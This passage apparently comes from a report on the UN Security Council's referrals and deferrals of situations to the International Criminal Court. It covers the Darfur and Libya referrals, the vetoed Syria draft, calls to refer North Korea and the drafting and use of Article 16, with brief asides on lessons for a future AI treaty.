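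In December 2014 Fatou Bensouda, who had succeeded Moreno Ocampo as Prosecutor, told the Council that she would "hibernate" her Darfur investigations and move resources to more urgent cases. She blamed the Council's failure to help secure arrests. The warrants remained in force, but her office largely stopped looking for new evidence. Since paragraph 7 ruled out UN funding, the Darfur investigations had to compete with all the others for money from the Court's members.

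### The trial of Ali Kushayb

The next progress came from Sudan, where the transitional government that followed al-Bashir's fall promised to work with the Court. In June 2020 Kushayb surrendered in the Central African Republic, a member of the Court that borders Darfur.

His trial opened on 5 April 2022 on 31 charges. The prosecution called 56 witnesses, according to the ICC's page on Darfur. On 6 October 2025 the judges convicted him of 27 counts of war crimes and crimes against humanity, including murder, rape, torture and persecution, committed between August 2003 and April 2004. This was the Court's first conviction for persecution on grounds of gender and its first after a Council referral.

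In December 2025 the judges sentenced him to 20 years in prison. They found that he had personally beaten prisoners with an axe, according to JURIST's *ICC sentences Sudan militia leader to 20 years for Darfur atrocities*. They counted his surrender, his age of 76 and his cooperation in detention in his favour. With credit for the time since his surrender, the sentence would end in June 2040. The defence has appealed against the conviction. In September 2026 the judges heard arguments about reparations, and the victims' lawyer said that many victims had waited more than two decades for redress, according to allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026).

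Ali Muhammad Ali Abd-Al-Rahman was convicted 20 and a half years after the referral. The Court took two years to issue a warrant, waited 13 for his arrest, and took a little over five to complete the trial. A faster Court would have saved some time at the beginning and end, but nearly two-thirds of the delay came from the failure to arrest him.

Al-Bashir has not reached The Hague. Sudan's transitional cabinet agreed in 2021 to hand him over, but the army seized power that October. In October 2026 he was 82 and in a military hospital near Khartoum, and his lawyer said he wanted to go abroad for medical tests, according to *Sudan's jailed former ruler seeks treatment abroad* (2026). Any member of the Court he travelled to would have a duty to arrest him.

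### A new war under the old referral

Fighting broke out across Sudan in April 2023 between the army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group that grew out of the Janjaweed. In July 2023 the Prosecutor announced an investigation into new crimes in Darfur. He did not need a new referral, because the Council's 2005 referral had no end date and he treated the new violence as part of the same situation.

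In October 2025 the RSF seized El Fasher, the capital of North Darfur. On 19 January 2026 Nazhat Shameem Khan, a deputy prosecutor, told the Council that war crimes and crimes against humanity had taken place there. According to the United Nations' *Rapid Support Forces Abuses Repeated “Town after Town” in Darfur*, her office had videos of RSF fighters celebrating executions of people from non-Arab groups and abusing corpses. She compared the killings with those in El Geneina, in West Darfur, in 2023. No judge had yet tested her office's findings at trial.

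Khan had to give the briefing by video because the United States, which had imposed sanctions on her in 2025, did not grant her a visa. In 2005 the American representative had said that she expected the Council to exercise "firm political oversight" of the Darfur cases. Human Rights Watch's *ICC's Work Vital for Justice in Darfur* (2026) reports that Khan also asked states for more resources.

Khan briefed the Council again in July 2026. Her office had interviewed important witnesses and come closer to linking the crimes to senior figures, according to allAfrica's *Sudan*, an account of the briefing. The RSF had not answered requests for cooperation, even though the duty to cooperate in paragraph 2 of Resolution 1593 applies to all parties to the conflict. The Sudanese government had answered most requests and helped a team from the Court work in Port Sudan. It also asked the Council to speed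 up the Court's work and help it obtain warrants, according to allAfrica's *Sudan Urges UN Security Council to Expedite ICC Action On Darfur Crimes* (2026).

The government had good reason to help investigate the RSF, its enemy in the war. It was less helpful with suspects from its own side, and Khan was still asking it to surrender al-Bashir, Harun and Hussein.

The 2005 referral is also limited to Darfur. In July, Khan warned that similar atrocities might follow in El Obeid, a city in the neighbouring region of Kordofan. The Court might be unable to prosecute crimes there unless the judges accepted that they were closely linked to the Darfur conflict.

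### Did the referral fail?

One view is that the referral failed because the Council did not support it. The Council ordered Sudan to cooperate, but did nothing when Sudan refused. It denied the Court UN money and ignored the Court's reports about al-Bashir's travels. France had predicted that the referral would help to prevent further atrocities, but the atrocities in El Fasher show that any such effect did not last. The Court has convicted only one person, a militia leader, and has tried none of the senior officials it wants.

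This view explains a lot, but it puts too much of the blame on the Council. Members of the Court had a treaty duty to arrest al-Bashir whether or not the Council put pressure on them, and they did not arrest him when he visited. The cases against the rebels failed partly because of problems with the evidence and disagreements inside the Court. Sanctions also might not have persuaded Sudan to hand over its own president.

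The other view is that the referral preserved the legal case until a trial became possible. The warrant against Kushayb remained in force after the Council lost interest and Bensouda suspended her investigations. When the government in Khartoum changed, the Court still had charges against him and jurisdiction to try him. The referral also let the Prosecutor investigate the killings in El Geneina and El Fasher without another vote.

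In 2005, Darfuris wanted the leaders behind the atrocities to face justice so that it would be safe to go home, as Olivia Bueno of Atrocities Watch Africa recalled for the Coalition for the ICC. The referral has largely failed to fulfil that hope, but it still achieved something important compared with no referral at all. Resolution 1593 gave the Court jurisdiction that outlasted several Sudanese governments, though it left the Court without reliable help in making arrests.

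A case cannot survive indefinitely without arrests, because witnesses die or move away. Al Jazeera's *إنهاء قضية عبد الله بندة.. ما مصير ملفات السودان بالجنائية الدولية؟*, an Arabic report on the end of Banda's case, quotes the Sudanese lawyer Nabil Adib on these difficulties. Kushayb's trial succeeded because enough witnesses could still describe what he had done 20 years earlier. An AI agency investigating a secret training run might not have that long, because a company could delete the relevant logs and models in an afternoon. Permission to investigate would be of little use if inspectors had to wait years to get in.

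## The Libya referral of 2011 and the referrals that failed

Libya is the only other country whose situation the Council has referred to the Court. The Council made the referral on 26 February 2011, less than two weeks after Libyans began protesting against their ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, and his forces started shooting at them. All 15 members voted in favour, including the United States and China, which had abstained over Darfur. Russia and China vetoed a draft resolution to refer Syria in 2014. The General Assembly, where every UN member has a seat, has repeatedly asked the Council to consider referring North Korea, without success.

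### A unanimous vote

The Security Council had waited for a commission of inquiry before referring Darfur, but it did not wait for one on Libya. The UN Human Rights Council had called for a commission only the day before. The Security Council relied on its own view that the attacks on civilians "may amount to crimes against humanity", which was enough for a referral under Article 13(b).

The UN Security Council's *6491st meeting* (2011), the record of the vote, shows that the meeting took 45 minutes. Several members voted for the referral despite doubts. India, which does not belong to the Court, would have preferred a more gradual approach but voted in favour because African and Middle Eastern members expected a referral to stop the violence at once. China cited the special situation in Libya and the concerns of Arab and African countries. Brazil objected to the exemption for nationals of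 non-party states, as it had in 2005, but this time it voted in favour.

Libya's diplomats seem to have made the difference. They had broken with Gaddafi, and on the day of the vote their mission wrote to the Council in support of the referral. India and Nigeria both mentioned the letter when they explained their votes. The Council could therefore override the government in Tripoli with the support of Libya's own representative. Sudan's ambassador, in the same situation in 2005, had denounced the Court.

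### What the Council copied from Darfur

The referral takes up five of the 28 paragraphs in Resolution 1970, which the United Nations' *In Swift, Decisive Action, Security Council Imposes Tough Measures on Libyan Regime* (2011) reproduces in full. Most of the others concern an arms embargo, a travel ban and a freeze on the Gaddafi family's assets.

The Council reused much of the Darfur text, including the reference to Article 16, the six-monthly reports, the exemption and the refusal of UN funding. It again set a start date (15 February 2011) but no end date.

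In 2011 the Council ordered only "the Libyan authorities" to cooperate, whereas in 2005 it had ordered all parties to the Darfur conflict to do so, including the rebels. The change mattered nine months later, when a militia captured one of the main suspects and the resolution did not clearly oblige it to hand him over.

### Fourteen suspects

Moreno Ocampo opened an investigation within a week. On 27 June 2011, four months after the referral, the judges issued warrants for Gaddafi, his son Saif al-Islam and his intelligence chief, Abdullah al-Senussi. The first Darfur warrants had taken two years.

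Progress then slowed, and the first Libyan suspect did not reach The Hague until December 2025. By July 2026 the Court had published warrants for 14 people, according to Human Rights Watch's *Libya* (2026), a statement on the first case to go to trial.

| Suspect | Position or alleged role | Outcome by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Muammar Gaddafi | Libya's ruler | Killed by rebels, October 2011 |
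| Saif al-Islam Gaddafi | His son | Killed by gunmen, February 2026 |
| Abdullah al-Senussi | Intelligence chief | Judges left his case to Libya, 2013 |
| Al-Tuhamy Khaled | Head of internal security under Gaddafi | Died, 2021 |
| Mahmoud al-Werfalli | Commander accused of executions in Benghazi | Killed, 2021 |
| Saif Sneidel | Accused of executions in Benghazi | Still wanted |
| Six men | Accused over crimes in the town of Tarhuna | Still wanted |
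| Osama Elmasry Njeem | Accused over Mitiga Prison, Tripoli | Still wanted, at liberty in Libya |
| Khaled El Hishri | Accused over Mitiga Prison, Tripoli | Trial due to open on 4 May 2027 |

Rebels killed Muammar Gaddafi before he could be sent to The Hague for trial, as Daily Sabah's *ICC judges clear Libyan suspect for trial over 'prison atrocities'* notes.

The cases of Saif al-Islam and al-Senussi depended heavily on who held them. A militia from Zintan, a town south-west of Tripoli, captured Saif al-Islam in November 2011 and kept him. Libya's new government asked the Court to leave both men to Libyan judges under the principle of complementarity. In 2013 the Court refused in Saif al-Islam's case, partly because the government could not get the militia to hand him over. It agreed in al-Senussi's case because the state had him in custody and was investigating the same conduct, and the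 judges considered it willing and able to try him. The Appeals Chamber upheld both decisions in 2014.

The following year a court in Tripoli sentenced both men to death, Saif al-Islam in his absence, after a mass trial that the UN's human rights office criticised as unfair. By deferring to Libya, the ICC had left al-Senussi to a less careful legal system that could impose the death penalty, which the Rome Statute does not allow.

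The Zintan militia released Saif al-Islam in 2017, citing an amnesty law, and he stayed nearby under its members' protection. He registered as a candidate for president in 2021, ten years after the Court issued a warrant for him. Unidentified gunmen killed him on 3 February 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *Libya* (2026). *ICC Deputy Prosecutor briefs UNSC on Libya developments* (2026) reports that in May the Court still could not close his case because it had no death certificate. Libya has since issued one.

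### The prison cases

The newest cases concern crimes committed after Gaddafi's fall. The Special Deterrence Force, a Tripoli militia also called Rada, ran Mitiga Prison. The militia is affiliated with the Presidential Council, which acts as head of state for Libya's internationally recognised government.

Germany arrested El Hishri in July 2025 and surrendered him that December. Prosecutors say he controlled the women's section of the prison and that the case may involve crimes against more than 900 detainees. At a hearing in May 2026 they described prisoners who had been whipped, hung from the ceiling and raped, and African migrants enslaved by the guards. Deputy Prosecutor Nazhat Shameem Khan's account to the Council that week is in UN Transcripts' *The situation in Libya* (2026), a machine transcript of the meeting. On 16 July the judges confirmed all 17 charges. El Hishri denies them,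 according to Reuters' *ICC confirms charges against Libyan war crimes suspect*.

Njeem is wanted over the same prison. Police in Italy, a member of the Court, arrested him in Turin on 19 January 2025 on the Court's warrant, but the authorities released him and flew him to Tripoli on a government plane. In January 2026 the judges reported Italy to the Assembly of States Parties because they doubted that it would cooperate in future. They could also have reported it to the Council, which had referred the situation, and Human Rights Watch's *Italy, Hungary’s Snub of ICC Arrests Should be a Wake-Up Call* (2026) points out that they did not explain why they left the Council out. The Council's failure to act on al-Bashir's travels may have made such a report seem pointless.

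In June 2026 a Tripoli court sentenced Njeem to seven years and four months for crimes against detainees. But in November the Court's acting prosecutor, Mame Mandiaye Niang, told the Council that Njeem was free and meeting ministers, according to Arab News' *15 years later, International Criminal Court is to open trial*. If Libya challenges the Court's case against Njeem, the judges will have to decide whether a sentence he does not appear to be serving counts as genuine justice.

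### Libya accepts the Court's jurisdiction

In May 2025 the government in Tripoli formally accepted the Court's jurisdiction over crimes on Libyan territory from 2011 to the end of 2027, according to Africanews' *ICC makes progress in investigating alleged war crimes in Libya* (2025). It did so through the same kind of declaration that Côte d'Ivoire made in 2003, without joining the Court.

The declaration gave the Court a second legal basis for its work. El Hishri's lawyers challenged both, arguing that the 2011 referral did not cover his case and that the declaration was invalid. The judges rejected the challenge on 15 July 2026. In Njeem's case the judges also confirmed the Court's jurisdiction but disagreed about its basis, according to JusticeInfo.net, a news site on international justice. That disagreement matters for Sudan because the Prosecutor is investigating new killings there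 under the 2005 referral, and Sudan has made no declaration.

Libya's consent is in dispute because the country has two rival governments. Osama Hammad, who leads the one in the east, says the Tripoli government had no right to make the declaration without parliament's approval. He also says courts in Benghazi have suspended it, according to Asharq Al-Awsat, an Arabic newspaper. The Court is working with the Tripoli government, which is internationally recognised but does not control the whole country.

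The declaration has also delayed the end of the investigation. In his May 2024 report to the Council (International Criminal Court, 2024), Karim Khan, then the Prosecutor, planned to complete the investigation phase by the end of 2025. Citizen Portal reports that his office later said the phase would continue beyond May 2026. By that month the office had extended some of its main lines of inquiry to the end of 2027, when Libya's declaration expires. Nazhat Shameem Khan attributed the extension to better cooperation since the declaration. Denmark, which supports the Court, reminded her of the earlier plans and asked for an update.

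### Did the referral serve a military campaign?

On 17 March 2011, less than three weeks after the referral, the Council authorised the use of force to protect Libyan civilians. NATO's air campaign helped the rebels overthrow Gaddafi. Critics, especially Russia, say that Western governments used the Court to prepare for the war and lost interest in it once they had won. In May 2014 the Russian ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, told the Council that the referral had fuelled the conflict and that the Court had ignored the civilians killed by NATO's bombs.

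There is good evidence that some governments wanted the referral to weaken Gaddafi. When the American ambassador, Susan Rice, welcomed it, she also repeated President Obama's call for Gaddafi to leave. Libya's envoy, Ibrahim Dabbashi, urged army officers to change sides to avoid facing trial at the Court. The Council mentioned the referral again when it authorised force in Resolution 1973. A speaker in the debate on that resolution listed the referral among the measures that had not been enough, according to a UN summary.

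The treatment of NATO also supports the critics. The judges issued their first warrants while NATO was bombing Gaddafi's forces. A UN commission later found that the strikes it examined had killed 60 civilians, but the Prosecutor has not charged anyone over the strikes. The exemption in Resolution 1970 protected American pilots from the Court, but not British or French pilots, whose countries are members.

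However, the Council did not agree to a war when it agreed to the referral. Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia all voted for Resolution 1970, which made the referral, and then abstained on Resolution 1973, which authorised force. In February Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, said that the first resolution did not authorise forceful interference in Libya, even indirectly. The governments that went to war used a referral that others had supported for different reasons.

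The Council dropped the referral after Gaddafi's fall, but the Court did not. In December 2014 the judges reported to the Council that Libya had failed to surrender Saif al-Islam, and the Council did nothing. The Prosecutor also published no new warrants between 2011 and 2017. But ten of the 14 suspects are wanted for crimes committed after Gaddafi's fall, and they come from both sides of the later civil war. The first suspect to stand trial will be a man from a militia linked to the government that Western states recognise. Evidence from the investigation has also helped Dutch prosecutors, who secured a 20-year sentence in January 2026 against an Eritrean man for smuggling and extorting migrants in Libya.

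China voted for the 2011 referral but now objects to the Court's work in Libya, mainly on grounds of sovereignty. On 18 November 2026 its deputy ambassador, Sun Lei, told the Council that international courts should not become tools for "selective pressure" and that the Court must respect Libya's judicial sovereignty, according to Xinhua's *China calls on ICC to uphold judicial impartiality, respect Libya's sovereignty* (2026).

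### The Syria veto of 2014

Syria signed the Rome Statute but never ratified it, so the Court could not investigate most of the crimes in its civil war without a referral or the government's consent. France drafted a referral that more than 60 countries co-sponsored. On 22 May 2014 it won 13 of the 15 votes, but Russia and China vetoed it.

The draft covered crimes by the government, its militias and armed opposition groups. It also contained the exemption that had mattered most to the Americans in 2005, and the United States voted in favour.

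Churkin said a referral would inflame the war, damage efforts to negotiate peace and prepare the ground for outside military intervention. He used Libya as his main example. He also accused France of seeking publicity with a draft it knew Russia would veto. China objected to referring a state without its consent and said the draft would endanger a political settlement.

Russia had an obvious interest in protecting the Syrian government, its ally, so its arguments about peace deserve some scepticism. But its fear about Libya had a real basis. Russia had voted to refer Libya to the court and then seen the country's government overthrown with the help of Western air power. That gave Russia a reason to be more careful the next time, even if it had cared little about Syria.

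Efforts to prosecute continued after the veto. In December 2016 the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, created a body to collect and preserve evidence for other courts. In January 2022 a German court sentenced a former Syrian intelligence officer to life in prison for crimes against humanity. But German courts can try only suspects they can reach, which in practice mostly means people who have come to Europe, not the senior officials who stayed in Damascus. Rebels overthrew the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, in December 2024. Any government that replaces his can accept the Court's jurisdiction by declaration, as Libya did, without a vote in the Council.

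### The calls to refer North Korea

In 2014 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that human rights abuses in North Korea amounted to crimes against humanity. That December the General Assembly voted 116 to 20, with 53 abstentions, to encourage the Council to consider referring the situation to the Court. It has repeated the call every year since. The Assembly can only recommend a referral, and nobody has put a draft referral of North Korea to a vote in the Council, where China or Russia could veto it.

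The Council did discuss the subject a few days after the 2014 vote. China and Russia opposed putting it on the agenda, but they could not veto a procedural vote, and 11 members voted in favour.

The resolution on human rights in North Korea passed without a vote in the General Assembly's human rights committee every year from 2016 to 2025. In November 2026 the United States demanded a vote and abstained, although it had supported these resolutions since the first one in 2005. It had asked the other states to remove all references to the Court, and they had refused. The committee adopted the resolution by 95 votes to 14, with 58 abstentions, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. forces first vote in a decade on North Korea human rights*.

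The American representative, Dan Negrea, said that his government's view of North Korea's human rights record had not changed. The newspaper suggests that President Trump's pursuit of a summit with the North Korean leader, Kim Jong-un, may have been another motive. But the United States also abstained that day on a resolution about Myanmar because of its language on the Court, which fits Negrea's explanation better. This was part of a wider American effort to remove references to the Court from UN texts, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Tries but Fails to Dilute UN Human Rights Resolutions* (2026).

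The committee kept the call for a referral but weakened the text around it. The 2025 version had included the commission's finding that crimes against humanity followed policies set at the highest level of the state. The 2026 version left this out and described abuses that "may amount to" such crimes.

### Which situations get through

Neither the gravity of the crimes nor the law explains the Council's choices. UN investigators had reported probable crimes against humanity in Darfur, Syria and North Korea, but the Council referred only Darfur to the Court. Sudan, Syria, North Korea and Libya were all non-members of the Court, so a referral was the main way for it to reach crimes committed inside any of them.

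Whether a referral passed depended on how far a permanent member would go to protect the government concerned. Gaddafi had no permanent member protecting him in February 2011, and even his own diplomats had deserted him. China disliked the Darfur referral but did not think it worth a veto. Russia was prepared to veto a referral of Syria, and governments have assumed that China or Russia would veto one of North Korea. Finding enough votes was not the main problem over Syria, and it need not be now. In November 2026 nine of the Council's 15 members belonged to the Court, and a resolution needs nine votes.

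Powerful states also protected themselves through exemptions in both referrals and in the Syria draft. Refaat (2023), in *Obstacles to the Application of International Justice*, observes that less powerful states see the Court as a tool of the Western powers. But he finds similar political choices when governments refer their own countries. Uganda, he argues, did so in 2003 to pursue the rebels it was fighting, and its own army escaped prosecution. Keeping the Council out of referrals would therefore not have made them impartial.

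Four cases cannot prove that having a protector among the permanent members decides whether a country is referred. Both countries that the Council referred are in Africa, and both that avoided referral are in Asia, so bias against African states could also explain the results. Separating the two explanations would require a vote on an African government with a determined ally among the permanent members, or on an Asian government without one.

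The number of failed referrals is also uncertain, because diplomats who expect a veto often do not draft a resolution, which leaves no vote to count. North Korea is known as such a case only because the General Assembly keeps raising it.

The lack of referrals since 2011 also has several possible causes. Russia blamed the experience of Libya. Relations between Russia and the West were also collapsing over Ukraine when the Council voted on Syria, and the American attitude to the Court has changed with each president. The four cases do not show which of these mattered most.

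Selective referral is also a weak argument for letting a suspect go. The Council's failure to send Syrian officials to The Hague has no bearing on whether El Hishri tortured prisoners in Tripoli. Selective referral does mean that victims in Syria and North Korea have had no comparable chance to see the people they accuse stand trial.

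## Deferral: how the Council can stop an investigation

The Council can also block an investigation or prosecution for 12 months by requesting a deferral under Article 16. It has done this twice, in 2002 and 2003, to protect peacekeepers whom the Court was not investigating. African governments later asked the Council to suspend the cases against the presidents of Sudan and Kenya, but it did not, and it has never suspended a case against a named person.

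### What Article 16 requires

Article 16 of the treaty, reproduced in Public.Law's *Deferral of investigation or prosecution*, lets the Council defer an investigation or prosecution only through a Chapter VII resolution. An appeal by the Council's president or by some of its members has no effect. The Council can renew a deferral only "under the same conditions", so each renewal needs another Chapter VII resolution.

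The word "request" is misleading, because the treaty forbids the Court to proceed once the Council has made one. Van der Vyver's law journal article *Deferrals of Investigations and Prosecutions in the International Criminal Court* describes the request as a binding instruction.

Article 16 does not limit the number of renewals, so the Council could keep a case suspended for decades. But supporters of the suspension have to win a new vote every year. If the Council deferred a case on 1 March 2027 and could not agree on a renewal, the Prosecutor could resume work on 1 March 2028 without anyone's permission.

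A deferral does not grant immunity. The charges remain in place, and the Rome Statute sets no time limit on prosecuting the crimes it covers. Once the 12 months end, the Prosecutor can pursue acts committed before or during the suspension.

The Council can refer only whole situations to the Court, but Article 16 covers any "investigation or prosecution", and governments have read that phrase to include the case against a single person. On that reading, the Council could suspend the case against a general while the Court continued to try the rebel commander who fought him.

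Article 16 does not mention arrest warrants, so it was unclear whether states would still have to arrest a suspect during a deferral. Three judges addressed the question on 9 June 2026, after an unnamed member state asked what it should do if Vladimir Putin wanted to attend peace talks it hosted. They wrote that a deferral would also suspend pending requests for arrest and surrender, according to the Italian newspaper report *Ucraina, la Corte penale internazionale «autorizza» Putin a viaggiare* (Scavo, 2026). They were not ruling on an actual deferral, so another panel could still disagree.

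### What can continue during a deferral

Some work can clearly continue during a deferral. Article 16 stops only proceedings "under this Statute", so national courts can still try the suspect, and UN bodies can still collect evidence, as the one for Syria does. The Court can also keep protecting witnesses, a general duty under Article 68.

It is less clear whether the Prosecutor can collect new evidence during a deferral, for instance by interviewing a dying witness. Van der Vyver notes that Belgium proposed at the Rome conference to let the Prosecutor preserve evidence that might otherwise disappear. The delegates did not put this into Article 16, although they wrote similar permission into other parts of the treaty. Under Article 18, a Prosecutor who has stood aside for a national investigation can ask the judges to authorise urgent steps to preserve evidence. Article 19 allows the same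 while the judges consider a challenge to a case.

A suspect's lawyer would argue that the drafters knew how to grant this permission and chose not to. The Prosecutor could reply that Article 57 gives the judges a general power to provide for the preservation of evidence, and that preserving evidence is not investigating. That reply is convincing for documents the Court already holds but weaker for new interviews, which are hard to tell apart from an investigation. The judges have never had to decide, because no deferral has interrupted an ongoing case. The drafters of an AI treaty could settle the question in advance by including a sentence like Belgium's.

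The treaty also has no rule on suspects in custody during a deferral. If the Council deferred the trial of Khaled El Hishri, who has been in The Hague since December 2025, the judges would have to decide whether to hold him for a year without a trial or release him and risk that he would not return.

### How the negotiators reversed the default

The first version of the clause gave the Council much more power. In 1994 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, sent the General Assembly a draft statute for a criminal court. Article 23(3) of that draft barred the Court from beginning a prosecution arising from a situation that the Council was handling under Chapter VII as a threat to peace or an act of aggression, "unless the Security Council otherwise decides".

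The United States supported this arrangement. It argued that a prosecutor might get in the way of the Council's efforts to deal with a conflict, and it wanted to be able to keep American citizens out of the Court. Its ambassador to the UN, Bill Richardson, told the Rome conference in 1998 that the Council had to play an important role in the Court's work. Many middle powers and developing countries did not believe that the Council could administer justice fairly, according to Musa's (2020) master's thesis, *The relationship between the UN Security Council and the International Criminal Court*.

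In August 1997, during the preparatory talks, Singapore proposed a compromise under which the Court could proceed even if the Council was dealing with the same conflict, unless the Council asked it to stop. This reversed the effect of the veto. Under the 1994 draft, the Council had to vote to let a prosecution begin, so one permanent member could block the case. Singapore's version instead requires a Council vote to suspend a prosecution, which one permanent member can block.

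The table applies both rules to the same four disagreements. It assumes a conflict that the Council is already handling under Chapter VII.

| Position in the Council | 1994 draft | Article 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 members want the case, one permanent member opposes it | Blocked | Goes ahead |
| 14 members want to stop the case, one permanent member insists on it | Blocked | Goes ahead |
| No one calls a vote | Blocked | Goes ahead |
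| Nine members want to stop the case and no permanent member objects | Blocked | Suspended for 12 months |

The Council had been adopting Chapter VII resolutions on Afghanistan for two decades when the Court opened an investigation there in 2020. Under the 1994 draft, the United States could probably have prevented any prosecution of the Taliban or of Americans by vetoing the Council's permission.

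The reversal was popular. Van der Vyver cites a June 1998 count of national positions by a team from the Coalition for the ICC, an alliance of campaign groups. Thirty-two delegations backed Singapore's approach, 11 wanted the Council to have no role, and only Malawi supported the 1994 rule. The count is a rough guide, because it covers just 44 of the roughly 160 states that went to Rome and omits the United States from the supporters of the 1994 rule. The 11 included Sudan and Libya, the two countries that the Council later referred to the ICC.

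The remaining argument was about how long a suspension could last. The United States hinted that it could give up the 1994 rule if suspensions had no time limit and the Court needed the consent of a suspect's own state, except after a Council referral, but it got neither. Canada proposed the 12-month limit in August 1997, and Spain proposed at Rome letting the Council renew a suspension. The final wording came largely from a British text of March 1998.

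Human rights organisations opposed Article 16 as an encroachment on the Court's independence, and many states disliked it, according to *Art.16 Deferral of investigation or prosecution*, a chapter in a legal commentary on the Rome Statute. The United States voted against the Statute as a whole.

### The attempts to use it

| Date | Who would have benefited | Vote in the Council | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
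| July 2002 | Peacekeepers from non-party states | 15 to 0 (Resolution 1422) | Deferral for 12 months |
| June 2003 | The same group | 12 to 0, 3 abstentions (Resolution 1487) | Renewed for 12 months |
| June 2004 | The same group | None | The United States withdrew its draft |
| July 2008 | Omar al-Bashir | 14 to 0, 1 abstention (Resolution 1828, which only noted the request) | No deferral |
| March and April 2011 | Six Kenyan suspects | None | No agreement |
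| November 2013 | Kenya's president and deputy president | 7 to 0, 8 abstentions | The draft failed |

### Resolutions 1422 and 1487: peacekeepers

In the weeks before the Rome Statute came into force in July 2002, the United States used the annual renewal of the peacekeeping mission in Bosnia to try to keep its citizens out of the new Court's reach. Bosnia had joined the Court that April, so the Court would have jurisdiction over crimes by Americans there.

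The United States first proposed complete immunity for people serving in the mission, so that only their own country could arrest or prosecute them, even after they had left it. A second proposal extended this to every UN peacekeeping operation. Other Council members rejected both proposals because they would in effect have amended the Rome Statute, which the Council has no power to do. On 30 June the United States vetoed the renewal of the Bosnia mission, which 13 of the 15 members supported. President George W. Bush later told Congress that he had vetoed it because the resolution did not protect American forces from the Court.

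The American ambassador, John Negroponte, had threatened to veto other peacekeeping missions besides the one in Bosnia. At an open meeting on 10 July, only India supported the American position. Two days later the Council gave way and unanimously adopted Resolution 1422, a compromise that Britain had done much to arrange.

The deferral ran from 1 July 2002 and covered people from non-party states in any operation that the UN had set up or authorised. The Council said it intended to repeat the request every July "for as long as may be necessary". It extended the Bosnia mission in a second resolution, adopted the same day as the first.

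The Council's request applied "unless the Security Council decides otherwise", which restored the 1994 rule for the people it covered. If an American peacekeeper had massacred civilians in Bosnia that autumn, the Court could have investigated only if the Council agreed, and the United States could have vetoed that decision. The request expired after 12 months unless the Council voted to renew it.

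Lloyd Axworthy, a former Canadian foreign minister, accused the United States of blackmail. Legal critics objected that the Council had not identified any threat to peace that a prosecution would cause. They also argued that the clause was meant for clashes between a particular investigation and the Council's work, but the Council had used it to suspend a whole category of cases that did not exist yet. Their third objection was that by promising to renew the request each year, the Council had prejudged a decision it should have made on the facts at the time. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a body of national legislators, called the resolutions "legally questionable".

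The wording of Article 16 gives the United States some support on the second point, because it lets the Council act before an investigation has "commenced". But nothing in the drafting history suggests that the negotiators had in mind a blanket request about unknown future events.

The Council renewed the request in June 2003 through Resolution 1487, but France, Germany and Syria abstained. Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, warned that making the renewal an annual routine would undermine the Court, the Council and the legitimacy of peacekeeping.

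By June 2004, photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq had made the request much harder to defend. Benin, Brazil, Chile, China, France, Germany and Spain indicated that they would not support another renewal. Even if Algeria and Pakistan, which were undecided, had voted in favour, the draft would have received only eight of the nine votes it needed. The United States withdrew it, and the deferral lapsed at the end of the month.

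In 2002 the United States forced the deferral through by blocking peacekeeping that the other members wanted. Musa points to the voting rule as the safeguard against abuse. The rule stops one state from imposing a deferral directly, but it does not stop that state from blocking peacekeeping until the others agree. Because the deferral had to be renewed, the others could let it lapse once the political mood had changed, without voting against the United States.

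The United States had already found a better way to shield its troops from the Court. In August 2003, when the Council authorised a force for Liberia, it gave each non-party state that sent troops exclusive jurisdiction over them. This exemption had no expiry date, and the Council used similar wording for Darfur and Libya.

### Can the Court check the Council's reasons?

The Court has never decided whether it must obey a deferral request from the Council when there is no real threat to peace, a question that Resolution 1422 raised.

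The Court could certainly check the form of the request. A letter from the Council's president, or a resolution that did not invoke Chapter VII, would not satisfy Article 16. Under Article 119 of the Rome Statute, the judges settle disputes about the Court's judicial functions, so they could decide for themselves whether the conditions had been met.

The substance of a deferral is harder for the Court to review, because the Charter gives the Council the job of determining what threatens peace, and the Council may know things about a negotiation that the judges do not. Van der Vyver calls this determination the Council's exclusive prerogative, but also argues that the Court should read the deferral power narrowly because it is an exception. The appeal judges in Abd-Al-Rahman's case left open the possibility of reviewing a referral, so the Court is unlikely to accept a deferral without examining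 it.

The most plausible position lies between these two. The judges could require the Council to have found a threat to peace and connected it to the investigation, without asking whether they would have made the same assessment. Resolution 1422 might have failed that test, because the Council said only that helping states contribute to UN operations was in the interest of peace and security.

The Court might not gain much by refusing a deferral request. In Resolution 1422, the Council also told UN members to take no action inconsistent with its request. If the judges ignored a future deferral, the Council could use its Charter powers to order states to stop helping the Court, which needs them to make arrests.

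### Al-Bashir and Resolution 1828

On 14 July 2008 the Prosecutor applied for a warrant against al-Bashir. A week later the African Union's Peace and Security Council asked the UN Security Council for a deferral, arguing that the case would endanger efforts to end the war in Darfur.

The request carried some weight because the mandate of the joint UN and African Union peacekeeping mission in Darfur was about to expire. Libya and South Africa, both on the Council that year, wanted the renewal to include a deferral. The final text, Resolution 1828 of 31 July, only took note of the African Union's concerns and of some members' intention to consider the matter further. Fourteen members voted for it. The United States abstained because it thought that even this wording would send al-Bashir the wrong signal, although it had not joined the Court and had tried four years earlier to renew its own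 deferral.

That September, President Nicolas Sarkozy of France suggested that his government might consider using Article 16 if Sudan changed its behaviour, including by removing Ahmad Harun, who was also wanted by the Court, from its government. Sudan did not do so. The African Union repeated its request after the judges issued the warrant in March 2009, but the Council never put a deferral to a vote. Gaeta (2026), in *Arrest Warrants and Peace Processes*, says that the unanswered requests caused tension between the Court and the African Union.

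Van der Vyver thinks the Council could not have granted the request. He reads Article 16 as applying only when the Council is itself dealing with the situation, and says it was not dealing with Darfur. The claim about Darfur is wrong, because the Council had kept Darfur on its agenda since the referral and had thousands of peacekeepers there by 2008.

He also finds it inconceivable that the Council would suspend an investigation it had requested. But the Council recalled Article 16 in the preamble to the Darfur referral, so it was at least aware of the possibility. A government might reasonably support an investigation in 2005 and want it paused during peace talks in 2008.

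His strongest objection is that the case had no peace process to disrupt, because the African Union began talks on Darfur only after the Court had acted against al-Bashir. This overstates the point, since the African Union had mediated a peace agreement in Abuja in 2006. But most of the rebel groups had refused to sign it, and no settlement was close in July 2008. Talks continued after the warrant and led to a 2011 agreement in Doha between the government and one coalition of rebels, though the largest groups stayed out.

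### Kenya
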